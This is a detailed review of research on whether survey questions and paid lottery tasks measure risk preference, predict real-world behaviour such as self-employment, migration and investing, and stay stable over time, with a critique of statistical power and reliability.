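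Bonin and colleagues tried to rule out that jobs shape attitudes to risk. If jobs do shape them, the link between the two should be strongest among the men who have worked longest. Instead, it was clearest among men with 16 to 28 years of experience and not significant among those with less or more. They concluded that people gradually sort themselves into suitable occupations as they learn about their talents and the labour market.

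This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. The coefficient is 0.033 (standard error 0.011) for the middle group and 0.005 (standard error 0.017) for the most experienced. When the researchers calculated earnings risk separately for each experience group, the estimates were somewhat further apart. But it isn't obvious why the link should disappear among the most experienced if men sort themselves into suitable jobs over time.

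The link appears among private-sector employees but not among public-sector employees, whose pay varies less. Men who rate themselves one point higher on the general question earn about 1.2% more than otherwise similar men in the same broad occupation. They may be paid more for taking riskier jobs within that occupation, but higher pay might also make people feel more able to take risks.

A better way to test whether jobs change risk attitudes is to follow the same people over time. *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization* (2026) does this with SOEP interviews from 2008 to 2018, to examine whether public-sector work makes people more risk averse. Another way is to ask people early in their careers. *Occupational Sorting of School Graduates* (2014) uses a different large survey, which measured the attitudes of school and university graduates around the time they started work.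 Those who were more willing to take risks tended to go into occupations with higher earnings risk. A long career can't have produced that link, so the result supports Bonin and colleagues' view that people choose jobs to suit their attitudes. It doesn't support their finding that the link is absent among less experienced workers.

Bonin, Falk and colleagues (2006), in a draft of *Direct Evidence on Risk Attitudes and Migration*, used SOEP data to study moves by working-age people between 97 German regions, which roughly correspond to local labour markets, from 2000 to 2004. About 4.8% moved at least once. The SOEP first asked its general risk question in 2004, after people had moved, so the researchers had to assume that their attitudes had been the same beforehand.

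People who answered 6 or higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have moved than everyone else. After controls for age, sex, education, marital status and origin, the difference was 1.2 points, or a quarter of the base rate. It shrank because young, single and well-educated people move more often and also tend to rate themselves as more willing to take risks. The correlation was only about 0.06 before the controls and about 0.03 after them. Risk attitude was much more strongly related to whether people moved than to how far they went.

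In the draft, Jaeger, Dohmen and colleagues acknowledged that moving might have changed people's attitudes. A successful move to a new city could plausibly make someone more confident about taking risks. In the published version, they found no evidence of this reverse causality and still considered the effect substantial given how rarely people move.

### Studies that measured attitude first

Caliendo and colleagues used risk attitudes from 2004 to predict who would become self-employed by the 2005 interview. Their sample included 8,708 working-age people who were not self-employed in 2004, and 147 of them became self-employed. This design includes people whose businesses would later fail, and running the new business can't have influenced their answers.

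The researchers sorted the ratings into low (0 to 2), medium (3 to 7) and high (8 to 10). The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the high group was than the low group to become self-employed, after controlling for education, age, work experience, income from capital and other characteristics. For the investment question, it compares people who would invest at least 80,000 euros with those who would invest nothing.

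| | Everyone | Employees in 2004 | Not working in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who became self-employed | 1.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| General question | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Finance question | +3.4 | +3.1 | no estimate |
| Career question | +4.1 | +3.2 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Investment question | +3.0 | +2.3 | +4.9 (not significant) |

These are large effects for such a rare event. By comparison, having a self-employed father raised the probability by 0.8 points. However, the table compares the two ends of each scale, so its figures aren't comparable with the one-standard-deviation effects given above. The medium group is much larger than the high group, and for its members only the career question showed a significant difference from the low group.

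The investment question predicts who becomes self-employed, although it didn't predict who was already self-employed in Dohmen and colleagues' analysis. A handful of very bold respondents seem to account for the result. Respondents who would invest 20,000 euros were only 1 percentage point more likely to become self-employed than those who would invest nothing, which was not a significant difference, while those who would invest the full amount were 7.6 points more likely. Judging by the shares in each group, fewer than 200 people in the sample would have invested 80,000 euros or more, and probably fewer than a dozen of them became self-employed, so the result could have changed considerably if a few people had decided differently.

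For the same reason, Caliendo and colleagues' conclusion that risk attitude matters only for people leaving a job is hard to accept. Only 69 people went from not working to self-employment, and the estimated effects for people without work aren't consistently smaller in percentage points than those for employees. The lack of a clear effect in this group doesn't show that there is none. There are still good reasons to expect a difference, since someone without work has less to lose by starting a business and may have few alternatives.

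Measuring the attitude first doesn't show that it caused people to start a business. Some of the 147 may already have been planning their business in 2004, and people who are about to resign have good reason to say they are willing to take career risks. A third factor, such as confidence in one's own abilities, could also raise both the rating and the chance of starting a business. This matters less for prediction, because a bank that wants to know which customers will start a business can use the answers whatever the cause, as long as it has them in advance.

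*Individual Differences in Risk Preference* applies a similar approach to 12 life events, including marriage and becoming self-employed, with data on 14,558 SOEP respondents. It uses propensity score matching, which estimates from people's background how likely each of them was to experience an event, and then compares those who did with similar people who didn't. Risk preference significantly predicted various events, while most of the events were not significantly associated with later changes in risk preference. This makes it less likely that the links in the earlier studies arose mainly because major life events had changed people's attitudes, although it doesn't rule out slower influences. In a sample this large, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to help much in predicting what any one person will do.

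General and combined measures predicted these events somewhat better than the specific questions. Dohmen and colleagues found the reverse, but they had chosen behaviours to match the specific questions, and none of those five questions asks about family life. They also measured attitude and behaviour in the same survey, which would favour the specific questions if people partly base those answers on what they already do. For example, someone might report a low willingness to take financial risks because they have never owned shares, but their answer can't reflect a marriage or a business that is still in the future.

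## Do paid lottery choices predict behaviour outside the laboratory?

Dohmen and colleagues used a paid lottery to check the SOEP question, but they used only the survey answers to predict everyday behaviour. Other researchers have tested whether lottery choices predict it too, by comparing people's choices in a paid task with what they do about their health, money and work. Some have found links, mostly weak ones, and others have found none.

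### Studies of a single task

In *Predicting Health Behaviors with an Experimental Measure of Risk Preference* (2008), Anderson and Mellor gave Holt and Laury's task to 1,091 American adults aged 18 to 87 and asked them about five risky behaviours. The more risk-averse participants were less likely to smoke, drink heavily, be overweight or go without a seat belt, and they reported fewer risky behaviours in total. Risk aversion had no clear link with speeding.

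The effects are small. *A survey of risk preference measures and their relation to field behavior* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2021) lists the link with obesity as significant at the 5% level and the links with smoking, heavy drinking and seat belt use only at the 10% level. In a sample of this size, these significance levels imply correlations of roughly 0.05 to 0.08. The SOEP's general question correlates at about 0.08 with smoking, so the paid task did only slightly worse here.

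Sutter, Kocher and colleagues (2013), in *Impatience and Uncertainty*, tested 661 pupils aged 10 to 18 at three Austrian schools. Pupils chose between a sure amount and a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of ten white and ten orange balls, usually for a prize of 10 euros. They faced a list of 20 such choices, in which the sure amount rose from a twentieth of the prize to the whole prize. On average, pupils valued the bet at about 43% of the prize, so they were mildly risk averse. The researchers ran the task in class during school hours and no pupil opted out, so the results don't come from an unusual group of volunteers.

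In the paper subtitled "Experimental Decisions Predict Adolescents' Field Behavior", pupils' lottery choices predicted only their body mass index, which was lower among risk-averse pupils. Risk aversion was not significantly related to smoking, drinking, saving or conduct at school. The subtitle's claim is based mostly on another task, in which pupils chose between money now and more money later. Impatient pupils were more likely to spend money on alcohol and cigarettes, had a higher body mass index, were less likely to save and broke more school rules.

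The same pupils filled in a similar list of choices for patience, and those choices predicted their behaviour, so confusion or boredom can't easily explain the weak results for risk. However, only 639 pupils gave complete and consistent answers, so Sutter and colleagues could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.1.

Verschoor and colleagues (2016), in *Lab and life*, ran Gneezy and Potters' investment task with 1,803 people from rural households in eastern Uganda. They tested whether people who invest more in the task also choose farming strategies with higher but less predictable profits. Those who invested more were more likely to buy fertiliser but not more likely to grow cash crops. The link with fertiliser was significant at the 1% level, but in a sample this large a correlation of only about 0.06 is enough to reach that level.

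Verschoor and colleagues suggest that experiments are good at capturing decisions that people bracket narrowly, or consider separately from the rest of their lives. Buying a bag of fertiliser may be such a decision. Switching to cash crops affects what the family eats and how it uses its land and time, so farmers are presumably less likely to treat it as a stand-alone gamble. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing which behaviours the task predicted.

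### What the reviews found

A researcher who tests enough behaviours will find some significant links by chance, so it helps to look at many studies together. Bokern and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, 11 of which compared at least one paid lottery task with field behaviour. They found the literature inconclusive, although the SOEP's general question seems to correlate with behaviour more often than lottery lists do. The next table shows counts of the results they list.

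| Measure and studies | Links tested | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Paid lottery tasks, all 11 studies | 76 | 16 (21%) |
| General risk question, all 11 studies that used it | 49 | 22 (45%) |
| Paid lottery tasks, in the six studies that used both | 54 | 9 (17%) |
| General risk question, in the six studies that used both | 36 | 9 (25%) |

If lottery choices were unrelated to behaviour, about 4 of the 76 links would be significant by chance. Four times as many are significant, so the choices do seem to be related to behaviour, unless researchers tend to leave out non-significant results. Still, about four out of five links are not significant.

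The general question looks twice as successful as the paid tasks, but much of its advantage comes from larger samples. Five studies used the question without a paid task, and all 13 links they tested were significant. Those studies had between 6,332 and 22,019 participants, whereas the six studies that used both measures had between 121 and 1,122. Within those six, the gap between the question and the tasks is small. Paid tasks have had mixed results in large samples. In a study of 9,682 people in rural Peru, a paid task predicted five of nine outcomes, including the use of fertiliser and the age at which women first became pregnant. In representative samples from eight EU countries, a different paid task predicted none of three energy-saving choices, such as switching to LEDs, at the 5% level.

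These counts don't show the size or direction of the links, and the studies differ in their tasks and in the behaviours they asked about. All but one of the 18 studies also relied on self-reported behaviour. As Bokern and colleagues point out, people may try to be consistent when they rate their willingness to take risks and then describe their habits in the same survey. That would produce correlations for the survey question but not for a lottery task.

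*Eliciting risk preferences that predict risky health behavior* describes a test of lotteries whose outcomes were states of health instead of money. In a general adult sample, a direct question about willingness to take risks still predicted risky health behaviour better than the lotteries did. When the researchers changed the framing of the lottery question in a seemingly harmless way, they also got significantly different estimates of risk preference and reached different conclusions about whether it predicted behaviour.

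In *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?*, Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 papers on environmental behaviour and combined 299 effect sizes from 39 of them in a meta-analysis. They found limited evidence that preferences measured in experiments strongly predict what people do. The overall link was significant only in studies that ran the experiment in the field, for example where people live and work. That fits the results from Uganda and Peru, but it is only indirect evidence about lotteries, because the overall estimate also includes measures of patience and generosity, and because many environmentally friendly habits involve little risk to the person who adopts them.

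### Comparisons on representative samples

Testing several measures on the same population is a better way to find the best one than comparing results across studies, because studies also differ in their participants and outcomes. In *Temporal stability, cross-validity, and external validity of risk preferences measures*, Galizzi, Machado and Miniaci (2016) tested several measures on a representative sample of 661 British adults from a large household survey. Each participant completed Holt and Laury's task and a version of Eckel and Grossman's, both for real money, and answered the SOEP questions about risk in general, in finance and in health.

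Galizzi and colleagues describe their evidence on field behaviour as mixed. Charness and colleagues, summarising the study, report that Holt and Laury's task was related to eating fruit and vegetables regularly, Eckel and Grossman's to having a private pension fund, and the self-rating to heavy drinking. None of the measures was related to smoking, junk food, regular saving or how far ahead people plan their savings. Bokern and colleagues summarise the study slightly differently, reporting that Holt and Laury's task was related to body mass index and the general question to the amount saved. In either summary, each measure predicts one or two of the eight or nine behaviours.

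Charness and colleagues ran the most widely discussed test, with 1,122 members of a representative Dutch panel. The participants came from different households and were aged 18 to 92, with an average age of 51. Each completed only one of five measures, so that answering one couldn't influence another. The measures were the SOEP questions (one general and one about finance), Gneezy and Potters' investment task, Eckel and Grossman's choice of one lottery out of six, Holt and Laury's list, and Tanaka and colleagues' longer task based on prospect theory.

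Everyone then completed three tasks framed as ordinary financial decisions. In the portfolio task, people divided 100 euros among three projects. The safest returned 60 cents per euro. The second returned either 20 cents or 1.40 euros with equal probability, and the third had a one-in-five chance of returning 4.20 euros and otherwise returned 20 cents. In the insurance task, people faced a 10% chance of losing 10 euros and could spend up to 2.50 euros on cover that paid out three times its price. In the mortgage task, they chose between a fixed interest rate of 7% and two variable rates, which started lower but could change by up to 2 or 4 percentage points a year.

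These tasks are closer to real life than an abstract lottery because the setting is familiar, but the situation is still artificial. The table shows which measures predicted behaviour in the tasks at the 5% level, after controlling for age, sex and income. The correlations for the portfolio task are calculated from the regression coefficients and their standard errors.

| Measure | People | Portfolio task (approximate correlation) | Mortgage task | Insurance task | Field behaviours predicted |
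|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOEP general question | 250 | Yes (0.14) | Yes | No | 0 of 6 |
| SOEP finance question | 250 | Yes (0.22) | Yes | No | 0 of 6 |
| Gneezy and Potters | 213 | Yes (0.21) | Yes | No | 0 of 6 |
| Eckel and Grossman | 241 | Yes (0.30) | Yes | No | 0 of 6 |
| Holt and Laury | 203 | Yes (0.15) | No | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Tanaka and colleagues | 215 | No (0.13) | No | No | 0 of 6 |

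The simpler measures predicted better than the complicated ones. Tanaka and colleagues' task, the most elaborate, was significantly related to the portfolio task only at the 10% level and was not significantly related to the other two. Charness and colleagues note that the simple measures may resemble the framed tasks more closely, which would give them an advantage. Framing also seems to matter, because Eckel and Grossman's task didn't predict the insurance task, even though both involve choosing among a few lotteries.

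Charness and colleagues asked about six behaviours: savings, the percentage of earnings in risky investments, investment property, financial insurance, a voluntary deductible on health insurance, and self-employment. They tested each behaviour against each of six measures. The main result, shown in the last column, is that none of the 36 regressions found a link that was significant even at the 10% level. In earlier work on the same panel, Noussair and colleagues also found that risk aversion, measured with five choices between a lottery and a sure amount, was unrelated to risky investments, property investments and loans.

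Charness and colleagues then pooled the four paid tasks by converting participants' choices into estimates of risk aversion. Two links were statistically significant at the 10% level. More risk-averse people were more likely to have financial insurance, as expected, but also more likely to own investment property, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

### How much the Dutch study can rule out

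In a sample of n people, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of giving a significant result (80% power) if the true correlation is 2.8/√n. Charness and colleagues had 203 to 250 people per measure, which puts that correlation at 0.18 to 0.20. They were therefore likely to detect correlations of about 0.2 or more, and likely to miss much smaller ones.

The situation is worse for most of the behaviours because many people chose not to answer the questions about their finances. The next table is based on the assumption that people skipped these questions equally often whichever measure they had completed.

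| Behaviour | People who answered | Approximate number per measure | Correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 499 | 90–111 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Risky investments | 529 | 96–118 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Investment property | 803 | 145–179 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Financial insurance | 803 | 145–179 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Voluntary deductible | 892 | 161–199 | 0.20–0.22 |
| Self-employment | 1,122 | 203–250 | 0.18–0.20 |

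Some of the outcomes are also rare. Only 4.2% of the sample were self-employed, or about ten of the people who completed each measure. The measures' correlations with the portfolio task, which participants completed in the same session, were only between 0.13 and 0.30. Correlations with decisions that people had made years earlier, for many other reasons, would almost certainly be lower, and the study had little chance of detecting correlations that small.

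The SOEP questions had a further disadvantage because Charness and colleagues reduced the 11-point scale to two categories, above 5 and 5 or below, so a person who answered 6 counted the same as one who answered 10. About 28% of people were in the upper category on the general question, and splitting a bell-shaped variable at that point lowers its correlations by about a quarter. In the German data, the general question has a correlation of about 0.09 with self-employment, which the split would reduce to about 0.07. A study of 250 people would detect a correlation of that size at the 5% level less than one time in five. The researchers also tried alternative specifications, but coding the answers differently cannot make up for such a small sample.

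A link was more likely to be detected for the finance question. Its correlation with shareholding in Germany was about 0.25, which would drop to about 0.18 after the split into two categories. A test with around 118 people had about a 50% chance of detecting a link of that size with risky investments, so the null result for this question is only weak evidence against a strong link.

Charness and colleagues call the lack of any significant link striking, and it is unusual. Even if none of the measures were related to any of the behaviours, three or four of the 36 regressions should have reached the 10% level by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of none doing so would be about 2%. They weren't fully independent, since the same people answered both SOEP questions, and tests of very rare outcomes often give too few significant results. Finding no significant links is not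 better evidence that the measures and behaviours are unrelated than finding three or four would have been.

### Why power from the observed effect can't support a null

Charness and colleagues tried to address this problem by calculating the power of their pooled regressions. They report a power of 82.5% for self-employment and conclude that the absence of an effect there is "deeply rooted". But in the same table, they estimate that 80% power would require 142,857 observations. These two numbers contradict each other. If a pooled sample of fewer than 900 people already gave 82.5% power, then 80% would require slightly fewer people, not over a hundred times as many. (The table's sample sizes also seem to be in the wrong order, since it lists 595 people for savings when only 499 in the whole study reported them.)

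The larger number is more plausible. It rests on the assumption that the true effect equals the estimated effect, which was close to zero. The coefficient for self-employment was −0.023, with a standard error of 0.123, so it was only 0.19 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were that small, an identical study would find a significant result about 5% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. Power calculated this way is therefore about 5%, not 82.5%.

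Even the corrected figure would add no information, because power calculated from the observed effect is determined by the p-value. Suppose a result is exactly at the 5% threshold. If the true effect equals the estimate, a repeat of the study is about as likely to be significant as not, so the observed power is about 50%. A less significant result always has lower observed power. A null result will therefore have low observed power whether the true effect is zero or the sample was too small to detect a real one.

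Researchers who use power to support a null result need to choose an effect size that would matter, without looking at their own estimate, and show that they would probably have detected it. The German results provide reasonable effect sizes, and the Dutch study was too small to reliably detect effects of that size.

For self-employment, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled measure runs from about −0.26 to 0.22. This means that people who are one standard deviation more tolerant of risk could be between 30% less likely and 34% more likely to be self-employed. The general SOEP question predicted a difference of 29% in Germany, so even the result that Charness and colleagues considered their most secure is compatible with a link of that size.

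In the pooled results, the interval for the correlation between risk-taking in the lottery and the share of earnings in risky investments runs from about −0.13 to 0.07. A correlation as large as 0.2 is therefore very unlikely for this combined measure.

However, the combined measure isn't very good. Average estimates of risk aversion differed greatly between the tasks, partly because 43% of those who did Eckel and Grossman's task chose the riskless option. As a result, about a third of the variation in the pooled estimates comes from which task people did rather than how they chose within it. This noise makes any link with behaviour look roughly a fifth weaker.

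### Do the Dutch and German results conflict?

The two sets of results on the survey questions are compatible. Dohmen and colleagues found small effects in thousands of people, and Charness and colleagues did not detect any in a group of 250. If the effects were equally small in both countries, a group of that size would usually miss them.

A larger Dutch study, *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023), makes this much more convincing. In it, 4,282 workers completed four paid tasks and answered four SOEP questions, about risk in general and in finance, career and health. Three of the tasks were lists of lottery choices. In the fourth, people divided 75 euros between an early, certain payment and a later one that might not arrive. The researchers compared these measures with savings, whether people had investments, the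 share of investments in financial assets, debt, self-employment, and two precautions against COVID-19. They corrected for random noise in most of the measures.

The table compares some of the results with those from Germany. Each figure shows how much more common the behaviour is, relative to its base rate, when the answer is one standard deviation higher.

| Question and behaviour | Germany | Netherlands |
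|---|---|---|
| General question, shares or other investments | +9% | +17% |
| Finance question, shares or other investments | +34% | +37% |
| General question, self-employment | +29% | +23% |
| Career question, self-employment | +43% | +34% |

The match isn't exact, and some of it is luck. The Dutch figures would be lower without the correction for noise. The Dutch study also deliberately included many self-employed people (35% of the sample), and this high base rate leaves less room for a large relative increase. But there is no sign that the SOEP questions predict behaviour in Germany but not in the Netherlands.

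The Dutch study also counters the objection that people may just be trying to give consistent answers. Bokern and colleagues took the data on savings, investments, debt and self-employment from official registers rather than from the survey. The general question predicted all five financial and occupational outcomes in the register data.

Dohmen and colleagues didn't use lottery choices to predict shareholding or self-employment in Germany, so the Dutch null result doesn't contradict their findings. The larger study largely agrees with the smaller one about the paid tasks. Of the 28 possible links between the four SOEP questions and the seven behaviours, 25 were significant at the 5% level, compared with only 7 of 28 for the four paid tasks. Only 2 of those 7 concerned money or work. Sample size can't explain this difference, because the same people completed all the measures.

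The paid tasks may still be weakly linked to financial behaviour. People who were one standard deviation more willing to take risk in the task with early and late payments were about 2 percentage points more likely to be self-employed, and the estimates for the lottery lists were similar but not statistically significant. The tasks were best at predicting social distancing, and all four predicted it. When Bokern and colleagues looked only at the 1,114 participants who showed no sign of misunderstanding the tasks, they found clearer links with having investments but little improvement for other behaviours.

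Charness and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that paid lottery tasks predict much behaviour outside the laboratory, though their data could not rule out small effects. They were wrong to extend that conclusion to the SOEP questions. Schneider and Sutter (2026) suggest in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that survey questions may predict behaviour better because the answers also reflect prudence and temperance, while the usual lottery tasks measure only risk aversion.

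## Do different measures of risk preference agree, and do they stay stable over time?

In the larger Dutch study, the same people answered survey questions and completed paid tasks, and their survey answers predicted far more behaviours than their task results did. The two kinds of measure may capture different things. If two measures rank people differently, they can't both be good measures of a single trait that drives behaviour.

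If two tasks measure the same trait equally well and have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is the square of each task's correlation with the trait. Two such tasks that correlate at 0.09 would each correlate at only 0.3 with the trait. Even a behaviour that depended entirely on the trait would then correlate at only 0.3 with either task. A behaviour that correlated at 0.3 with the trait would correlate at 0.09 with either task, which is about the correlation between the SOEP question and smoking.

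### Thirty-nine measures on the same people

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), 1,507 healthy young adults in Basel and Berlin spent a whole day completing 39 measures. Of these, 22 were self-ratings, including the SOEP questions, the DOSPERT scale and questionnaires on thrill-seeking and impulsivity. Eight were reports of how often participants did things like drink, smoke, take drugs and gamble. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, including lottery choices, the balloon task, a card game and a test of how late people react to danger in traffic.

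After controls for age, sex and city, the average correlation was 0.20 between two self-ratings, but only 0.08 between two behavioural measures and 0.06 between a self-rating and a behavioural measure. Frey and colleagues also ranked all participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural tasks, these averages were bunched together almost as tightly as if the ranks had been random. If the tasks had agreed, some people would have averaged near the top and others near the bottom.

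They then fitted a bifactor model, which researchers also use for intelligence tests. It splits the variation in each measure into a part due to one general factor, a part due to a more specific factor shared with related measures, and a remainder unique to that measure. The general factor, which they call R, accounted for a substantial part of the variation in several self-ratings and frequency reports, but for little or none in the behavioural tasks. DOSPERT's health scale was among the measures most closely related to R, with a correlation of 0.79, and the SOEP's general question had a correlation of 0.57. The seven specific factors covered health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries.

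The whole model explained only 31% of the variation in the measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. When the researchers kept only the 13 measures that fitted best, none of which was a behavioural task, the model explained 53% of the variation and R accounted for half of that.

The choice of measures probably influenced this result. Thirty of the 39 were self-reports, so a factor capturing what most measures share was likely to reflect self-reports. Participants also filled in the questionnaires one after another, which may have made their answers more alike. Frey and colleagues reply that participants did the behavioural tasks one after another too, and the results of those tasks still didn't agree. R also correlated weakly with personality ratings that 297 of the participants had given about two years earlier, so it can't just reflect their mood on the day.

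### Lottery tasks compared with each other

The average of 0.08 may understate how well lottery tasks agree, because it includes tasks such as pumping up a balloon and reacting to traffic, which are very different from choosing between gambles. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks that were more alike: the bomb task, a list of sure amounts against a lottery, Holt and Laury's list, and a version of Eckel and Grossman's choice of one lottery out of six. The correlations between these tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. The roughly 90 such correlations they found in earlier studies ranged from −0.33 to 0.86.

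The tasks also gave very different estimates of the students' average risk aversion. The estimated ρ was 0.39 in the choice among six lotteries, about 0.6 in the bomb task and Holt and Laury's list, and 0.84 in the list of sure amounts. For a 50% chance of 300 euros, a ρ of 0.39 implies a certainty equivalent of about 97 euros, whereas a ρ of 0.84 implies about 4 euros. The estimate of 0.84 is imprecise, but the two certainty equivalents would be far apart at any plausible value. Zhou and Hey's *Context matters* likewise found that estimates of risk aversion depended heavily on the task, and less on the theory used to interpret the answers.

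Differences between tasks in average ρ are a serious problem for anyone using ρ in an economic model, but they matter less for predicting who will smoke or buy shares. A task that made everyone look equally more cautious would still rank people in the same order.

For each student, Holzmeister and Stefan worked out the range of ρ implied by each choice and checked whether the ranges from different tasks overlapped. The four tasks make six pairs, and on average the ranges overlapped in 2.8 of them, compared with 1.3 if choices were purely random. A simulation in which each student's choice in one task was independent of their choices in the others gave a similar result. The correlations are clearly positive, so the students' choices weren't independent, but counting overlaps is too crude to detect correlations of about 0.3.

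*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six tasks for measuring risk preference. As Holzmeister and Stefan summarise it, people's choices varied substantially between tasks even after the researchers allowed for random error and differences in numeracy. Participants also didn't consistently follow either expected utility theory or prospect theory across tasks. This inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement, because someone who weighs payoffs and probabilities in one task but mainly tries to avoid the worst outcome in another will appear to have two different risk preferences.

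Pedroni and colleagues converted the choices people made in the tasks into the parameters of a model, which takes the prizes and odds into account. According to Mata and colleagues, this didn't raise the correlations between tasks, which suggests that different prizes and odds aren't the only reason the tasks disagree.

*The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods in which 88% of people switched at least once between risk-averse and risk-seeking choices. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each method classifies people as risk seeking. If each method classified 30% of people as risk seeking, and the six results were unrelated, 88% would switch at least once. But people with a stable preference would also switch fairly often if the methods were noisy.

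Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that people knowingly take different amounts of risk in different tasks, so this variation isn't simply inconsistency. Right after each choice, they asked the students how risky they thought it was, and the students gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Students who were better with numbers or understood the tasks better were no more consistent than the rest. The ratings make it unlikely that the students chose blindly, but a person can notice that a choice is risky without having thought much about whether they want to take the risk.

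### Random error and real change

People may also score differently when they take the same measure again. Mata and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that, after five years, the correlation between first and second scores was about 0.5 for self-ratings and about 0.2 for lottery choices. The correlation for self-ratings was barely lower after ten years. Major personality traits are slightly more stable, with a correlation of about 0.6 after ten years, while life satisfaction and self-esteem are less stable, at 0.35 to 0.4.

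Retest correlations do not capture changes in the average, such as the drop in the SOEP answers in 2009. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) describes systematic changes in risk preferences over the life cycle, after economic crises and natural disasters, and with temporary emotions or stress. She concludes that individual risk preferences are moderately stable, whereas economists traditionally assume they are perfectly stable.

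A retest correlation of 0.5 could mean that people changed or that the measure is noisy. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, separated these explanations using the largest collection of data on the subject. They gathered 358 measures from 33 panels that questioned the same people repeatedly, with 579,114 respondents, and calculated 74,264 retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years. Their category of behavioural measures includes both hypothetical and paid gambles.

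Their method relies on the fact that error and change affect the correlation at different times. Random error lowers it immediately, even if people repeat the measure the next day, and doesn't lower it any further as time passes. Real change builds up gradually. The model expresses this as:

r(t) = reliability × [1 − change × (1 − stability^t)]

r(t) is the retest correlation after t years. Change is the share of reliable variation that comes from factors that can shift over time, and stability is how much of those factors carries over from one year to the next. When t is zero, the bracket equals 1, so the correlation equals the reliability. After many years, stability^t approaches zero, so the correlation levels off at reliability × (1 − change).

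For example, if reliability were 0.61, the change share 0.5 and yearly stability 0.8, the retest correlation would be 0.55 after one year and 0.40 after five, and would eventually level off at about 0.31. If people never changed, it would stay at 0.61. By fitting the curve to many intervals at once, the researchers can estimate how much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is present from the start.

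| Type of measure | Estimated reliability | 95% interval | Lowest and highest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 | work 0.52, recreation 0.66 |
| Frequency reports | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | ethics 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 | insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

So about three quarters of the variation in the behavioural tasks is random error, compared with about 40% for self-ratings. The remaining 60% for self-ratings closely matches the correlation of 0.60 between answers to SOEP's general question given a few weeks apart. Most of the instability in lottery choices also seems to be error rather than change, since the five-year correlation of 0.2 is only slightly below the 0.25 expected if preferences had stayed the same.

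The model can't identify short-lived changes. If someone's mood makes them reckless on Monday and cautious on Friday, and the panel next interviews them a year later, the difference counts as error. Only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations come from tasks, so the evidence on them is also much thinner than the total suggests. In the Berlin part of their study, Frey and colleagues had 109 people repeat all the measures after six months. The average retest correlation was 0.46 for behavioural tasks, 0.65 for frequency reports and 0.68 for self-ratings. Tasks may work better in a supervised laboratory than in a household survey, although the uncertainty around the 0.46 is large. R had a retest correlation of 0.85, much higher than the typical single measure.

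Self-ratings are most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old, so a rating someone gives at 20 is a poorer guide to their later attitude than one they give at 45. Bagaïni and colleagues found no such pattern for behavioural tasks. They also found that measures with several questions or choices are considerably more reliable than measures with only one.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

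Bagaïni and colleagues used 28 of the panels to test whether measures agree. They calculated 65,432 correlations between measures that the same people had completed in the same wave, and the average was 0.17. Measures agreed best when they were of the same type and concerned the same area of life. The researchers describe correlations between different types as around 0.1 or smaller, though the correlation between self-ratings and tasks is 0.15.

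The fourth column of the next table shows how high each correlation could be if the two types of measure captured the same thing and differed only by random error. This ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The last column divides the observed correlation by the ceiling to give a rough estimate of the correlation without error.

| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues | Ceiling from reliabilities | Bagaïni correlation ÷ ceiling |
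|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency reports | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Self-rating and task | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-rating and frequency report | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Task and frequency report | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that measures meant to capture the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher. None of these averages reaches that level.

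Frequency reports are as reliable as self-ratings, so measurement error can't explain why they agree so poorly with the other measures. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that they reflect much more than an appetite for risk. For example, people need a car to drive dangerously, and heavy drinkers may be addicted. Frequency reports also record real-world behaviour, so the bottom two rows can be read as tests of how well the other measures predict it. Self-ratings predict it poorly, and tasks do so even less well. The averages include many mismatched pairs, such as a rating of willingness to take risks at work and a report of how much someone smokes, so they understate how well a well-chosen question can predict behaviour.

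Error could explain most of the disagreement between behavioural tasks in these panels. Their average correlation is 0.20, and with reliabilities of 0.25 it could hardly be higher. Bagaïni and colleagues found little support for poor reliability as the main reason why measures disagree, but most of the pairs they compared don't involve a behavioural task. In their regression, the reliability of a pair of measures accounted for less than 1% of the differences in how well pairs agreed. Reports of smoking, for example, are very reliable but only weakly related to measures of other risks. The regression shows that making measures more reliable isn't enough to make them agree in general, but error could still be important for lottery tasks, which have much more of it.

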